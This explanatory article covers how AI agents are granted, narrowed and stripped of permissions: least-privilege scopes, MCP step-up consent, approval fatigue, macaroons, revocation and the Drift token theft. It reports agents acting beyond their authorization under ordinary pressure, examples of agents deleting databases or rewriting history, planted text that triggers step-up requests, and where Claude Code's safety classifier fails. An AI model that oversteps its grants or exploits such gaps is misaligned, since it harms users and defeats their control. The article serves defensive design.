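The usual rule for choosing a scope is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that this rule doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose a task requires a set of operations T, and a grant F allows a set of operations A(F). F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F). F is smaller than another grant G if G allows everything F does and more, that is, if A(F) ⊂ A(G). Two sufficient grants can each allow something the other doesn't, in which case neither is smaller.

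This happens when a program needs to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Two of Google's scopes are sufficient, and no smaller grant is available:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Xu estimates the values in the last column from each method's type and name. The first scope reaches fewer services but lets the agent change more, while the second gives the agent more data that it might leak. Which scope is safer depends on which risk worries the user more.

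Xu looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no unique smallest grant. The figure was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these figures don't measure how often a working agent would face the problem. Microsoft also rates its permissions on a four-level scale, but the ratings often don't settle the choice. For one task, a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) has the same rating as one that reaches 355.

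Xu then offered six frontier models a mix of minimal and larger grants and asked them to choose the one with the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. A benchmark that checked only whether the grant was minimal would have missed nearly all of these poor choices.

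Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This makes sense for an administrator setting up a company's agents, but someone booking a holiday is unlikely to want to compare 286 methods with 565. Service providers could help more by offering narrower permissions. Whenever two sufficient grants overlap, a new permission covering only the overlap would be smaller than both and still allow the task.

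### Harm within the scope

An agent can also do damage with only the permissions it should have. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot tests, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. The scope specified the permitted action and the account but not how many payments the user wanted. Likewise, a scope for sending mail must also limit the recipients to prevent an agent from emailing the user's appointments to the wrong person.

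Agents also exceed their authorization when no attacker is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which each task has a boundary that the situation pressures the agent to cross. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that agents acted outside their authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs on this benchmark, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection. Protecting a model from prompt injection would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

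PAuth would catch an email to a stranger if the user's request specified the recipient. But it can approve a call automatically only if conventional software can work out what the call should contain. If that requires a language model's judgement, PAuth treats the call as unpredictable and asks the user. For example, the hotel's server can check that the travel assistant booked the cheapest hotel on a list, but it has no correct answer to check against if the task was to book a hotel the user would like. An OAuth token with a price limit would allow any booking within that limit without asking the user, even if the agent had chosen badly.

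## Asking again, delegating onward and revoking access

However carefully a user chooses an agent's permissions, the task may turn out to need more. Suppose the travel assistant has a token for reading the calendar, books a flight and then tries to add it to the calendar. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the refusal starts a procedure called step-up authorization:

1. The calendar server rejects the call with an "insufficient_scope" error and names the scope the call needs, here "calendar.write".
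2. The client adds this scope to the ones it requested before, so that the new token keeps the old permissions.
3. The client sends the user back to the authorization server, which asks for consent to the longer list and issues a new token.
4. The client tries the call again. After a few failures, it should treat the refusal as permanent.

The Model Context Protocol specification also advises servers to name every scope an operation needs at once, so that users don't face several requests in a row. Not every client has kept up with the specification. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from February, describes a version of the coding tool Cursor in which the user had to log out completely to grant more access.

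Step-up lets users start with narrow permissions, but the permissions only grow after that. The procedure has no step for giving up "calendar.write" once the flight is in the calendar. Attackers can also exploit step-up by planting text that leads an agent to call a tool that needs more access. The client will then ask the user for that access, and the request will look much like a legitimate one.

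### Approving a particular act

A user who agrees to "calendar.write" has allowed changes to the calendar but hasn't approved any particular change. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production database. The user granted it "admin:write" three hours earlier, so the token is still valid, the scope is sufficient and the deletion goes ahead.

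RFC 9470, an OAuth extension, solves part of this problem by letting a server reject a token and demand a fresh sign-in if the user signed in too long ago. MCP had not adopted it as of September 2026. Step-up authorization does not replace it, because it would give the agent more access just when nobody was watching. Even a fresh sign-in shows only that the user is present, so the server still can't tell whether they want the database deleted.

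WorkOS therefore recommends a separate approval for each destructive action. The server pauses the call and sends the user to a web page to sign in and confirm. It ties the approval to that user and to a hash of the call's details, so an agent can't get approval to delete a test database and then use that approval to delete the real one. The approval works once and soon expires. MCP has a way to open such a page, but the server must check who opens it, since an attacker could send the link to someone else.

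If the user is away from the computer, the agent can use a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent contacts the authorization server, which sends a request to the user's phone, and the agent can do other work while it waits. This is useful for occasional decisions, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that it cannot keep up with the number of actions that autonomous agents take.

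### Approval fatigue

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), makes the same argument about consent in general. In one example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. The agent may make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. If it had to ask about each call, the analyst would soon start approving requests without reading them. More approval requests could therefore make the system less safe.

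*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a research vendor replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

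The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have tired faster. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the gap is large, and the drop during a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of those plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that they read the plans.

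An agent can ask the user only about risky actions instead of every action. South suggests letting routine actions proceed and sending unusual ones to the user through CIBA. Claude Code now does something similar, using a language model to check actions and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval.

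This depends on recognizing which actions are risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests of an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

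Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. PAuth could reduce how many cases need human judgement, because it approves calls that conventional software can derive from the user's signed request. For the remaining cases, it makes sense to send approval requests only for the few actions that would do serious harm, because users are then more likely to read them.

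### Passing on less authority

Agents can also give part of a task to other agents. The travel assistant might ask a specialized booking agent to reserve the hotel. If it hands over its own token, the booking agent can also change the calendar. The assistant should instead narrow the authority before passing it on, which is called attenuation.

Common software for building agents doesn't narrow authority at each handover by default. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that all three leave this to the developer. MCP has no mechanism for it either. Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated an attacker taking over a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all of them with a shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with narrowed tokens. These figures mostly follow from the setup, because the shared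 token allowed everything and each task needed only one or two actions. But they do illustrate why narrowing matters more as a company connects more tools, since every new tool adds to what a shared token allows, while a narrowed token still allows only what the task needs.

The assistant can narrow a token through token exchange, by sending its token to the authorization server and asking for a weaker one for the booking agent. The server applies its own policy and keeps a record of what it issued, which helps with revocation. However, agents must contact the server at every handover. The standard also doesn't guarantee that the new token will be narrower, because that depends on the server's policy.

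Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add a restriction without contacting anyone. They use HMAC, a keyed hash that combines a key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

Suppose a travel service issues a macaroon with the identifier "trip-42" and keeps a secret key, K. The assistant wants to add two restrictions before passing it on. The codes form a chain:

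```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "trip-42")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "hotels only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "at most $200")
```

Each code is the key for the next. The service gives the assistant the identifier and s0. The assistant computes s1 and s2, then gives the booking agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s2, but not s0 or s1. When the booking agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks that the result matches s2. It then checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

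If the booking agent deletes "at most $200", the service's calculation ends at s1. The agent would have to supply s1 to pass the check, but it has only s2 and cannot reverse the hash. Changing the limit to $2,000 fails too, because the agent would need s1 as the key to compute the new code. But it can use s2 as a key to add another restriction, such as "Lisbon only", and pass the result to a third agent.

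The chain protects the restrictions only if the assistant doesn't leak an earlier version of the macaroon. Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder. Any service that checks macaroons needs K, which also lets it create new ones. This is fine within one company but awkward between companies that don't trust each other. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one.

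### Alice, Bob and longer chains

Both methods assume that someone has already turned the user's wishes into suitable restrictions. South and colleagues give an example with two agents, a project manager called Alice and an accountant called Bob. The user asks Alice in plain English for some financial data. Alice forwards the request to Bob with a description of what the user has authorized. Bob replies with a structured interpretation that allows read-only access to the "transactions2025" dataset, limited to the total amount and the vendor name. The user or Alice approves this, and the system logs it.

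This can catch a misunderstanding before Bob opens any data. It is much weaker if Alice gives the approval, because an attacker who has misled Alice could get it to approve something too broad. The database or another system outside Bob's language model also needs to enforce the restrictions.

It can also be hard to tell from a sub-agent's work whether the user wanted it done. In Claude Code, the main agent's instructions take the place of a user's message, so every task a sub-agent receives looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover, when it is still clear that an agent chose it. A second check reviews the sub-agent's actions before its results go back, in case something it read has misled it, but this check can only attach a warning.

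IETF drafts address parts of the problem. South describes one, *Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, which keeps the original user and client identified when an agent exchanges one organization's token for another's. Another draft, *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, lets an agent use proof of identity from a company's sign-in system to get access to an outside service, so the company can control which applications connect.

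These drafts help services track who is involved, but services must also check that nobody in the chain has widened the authority. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let every service trace authority through several agents back to a person. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. For example, a hotel's server has no general way to check whether another company's "bookings.manage" is narrower than "travel.write".

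By the end of August, Dantuluri and Sundi still knew of no standard profile in which each handover produces a narrower, short-lived token tied to the recipient, with enforcement outside the model. Their own broker does all this in about 160 lines of Python, so building such a system is easier than getting many organizations to accept the same one.

### Why revocation can be slow

A user who notices an agent misbehaving can withdraw consent, but the agent may not stop immediately. Withdrawing consent changes a record at the authorization server but not the tokens already issued, so a token that contains its own permissions works until it expires.

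This delay matters more for agents than for people. An agent that makes one call every two seconds can make 1,800 calls before a token with an hour left expires. A five-minute token would reduce this to 150, but the agent would have to renew it twelve times an hour. The calendar server could instead check every call with the authorization server. That would end access almost immediately, but every call would then depend on the authorization server being available.

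The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a compromise in which the authorization server notifies other services when someone revokes access. It works only for services that receive and act on these notifications. South also suggests limiting a token to a fixed number of calls, which would reduce the damage if revocation is late. This would stop an agent from copying thousands of records one by one, but it would do less against a single call that deletes a database. The services that accept the token would also have to keep a shared count of calls.

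Chains of agents make revocation harder. If the travel assistant loses its access, the booking agent may still have a working token. With token exchange, the authorization server at least has a record of the tokens it issued, but with macaroons, the issuer may have no record of the narrower versions. The issuer can still invalidate all of them by discarding the original macaroon's key, because every chain starts from that key, but any other service with a copy of the key must discard it too. South calls revocation in these systems a largely unsolved problem. The white paper also recommends removing a compromised agent's identity from every connected system, because an agent that remains registered is still a threat after its tokens are gone.

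### The Drift theft

An incident in August 2025 shows what revocation can and cannot do. Many businesses had used OAuth to connect Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Hackers obtained Drift's access and refresh tokens and used them to copy data from those businesses.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the attack. The hackers queried records of customers, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, including Amazon's cloud service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft might have affected more than 700 organizations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) referred to "a small number of customers". The two statements are compatible,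 since Google was counting potential victims and Salesforce has far more than 700 customers.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August to at least 18 August | Hackers copy data from Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | Hackers use tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens |
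| 28 August | Salesforce disables Drift's connection, then those of all Salesloft products. Google confirms the email theft and revokes the email tokens |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores the other Salesloft connections but not Drift's |

The hackers could use Drift's tokens directly, so they didn't need to trick its language model. Larsen and colleagues do not explain how the hackers got the tokens. Tying each token to a key might have stopped them if they only copied the tokens, but not if they could also use Drift's keys. Short-lived access tokens would have given limited protection, since the hackers also had refresh tokens. Tighter scopes would have reduced what they could copy from each business.

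Revoking tokens closed the route into Salesforce 12 days after the first known theft, but it did not affect the email tokens, which Google revoked 19 days after the hackers had used them. Disabling an app's whole connection, as Salesforce did on 28 August, is blunter, but it also covers tokens that nobody has yet identified as stolen. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026), the company did the same to an app called Klue Battlecards after another security incident.

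Neither measure could recover the stolen data, and any password or cloud key in it would keep working after Drift lost its access. Google therefore told affected businesses to search their records for exposed keys and replace each one. The hackers had deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived, so the businesses could investigate what the hackers had taken.
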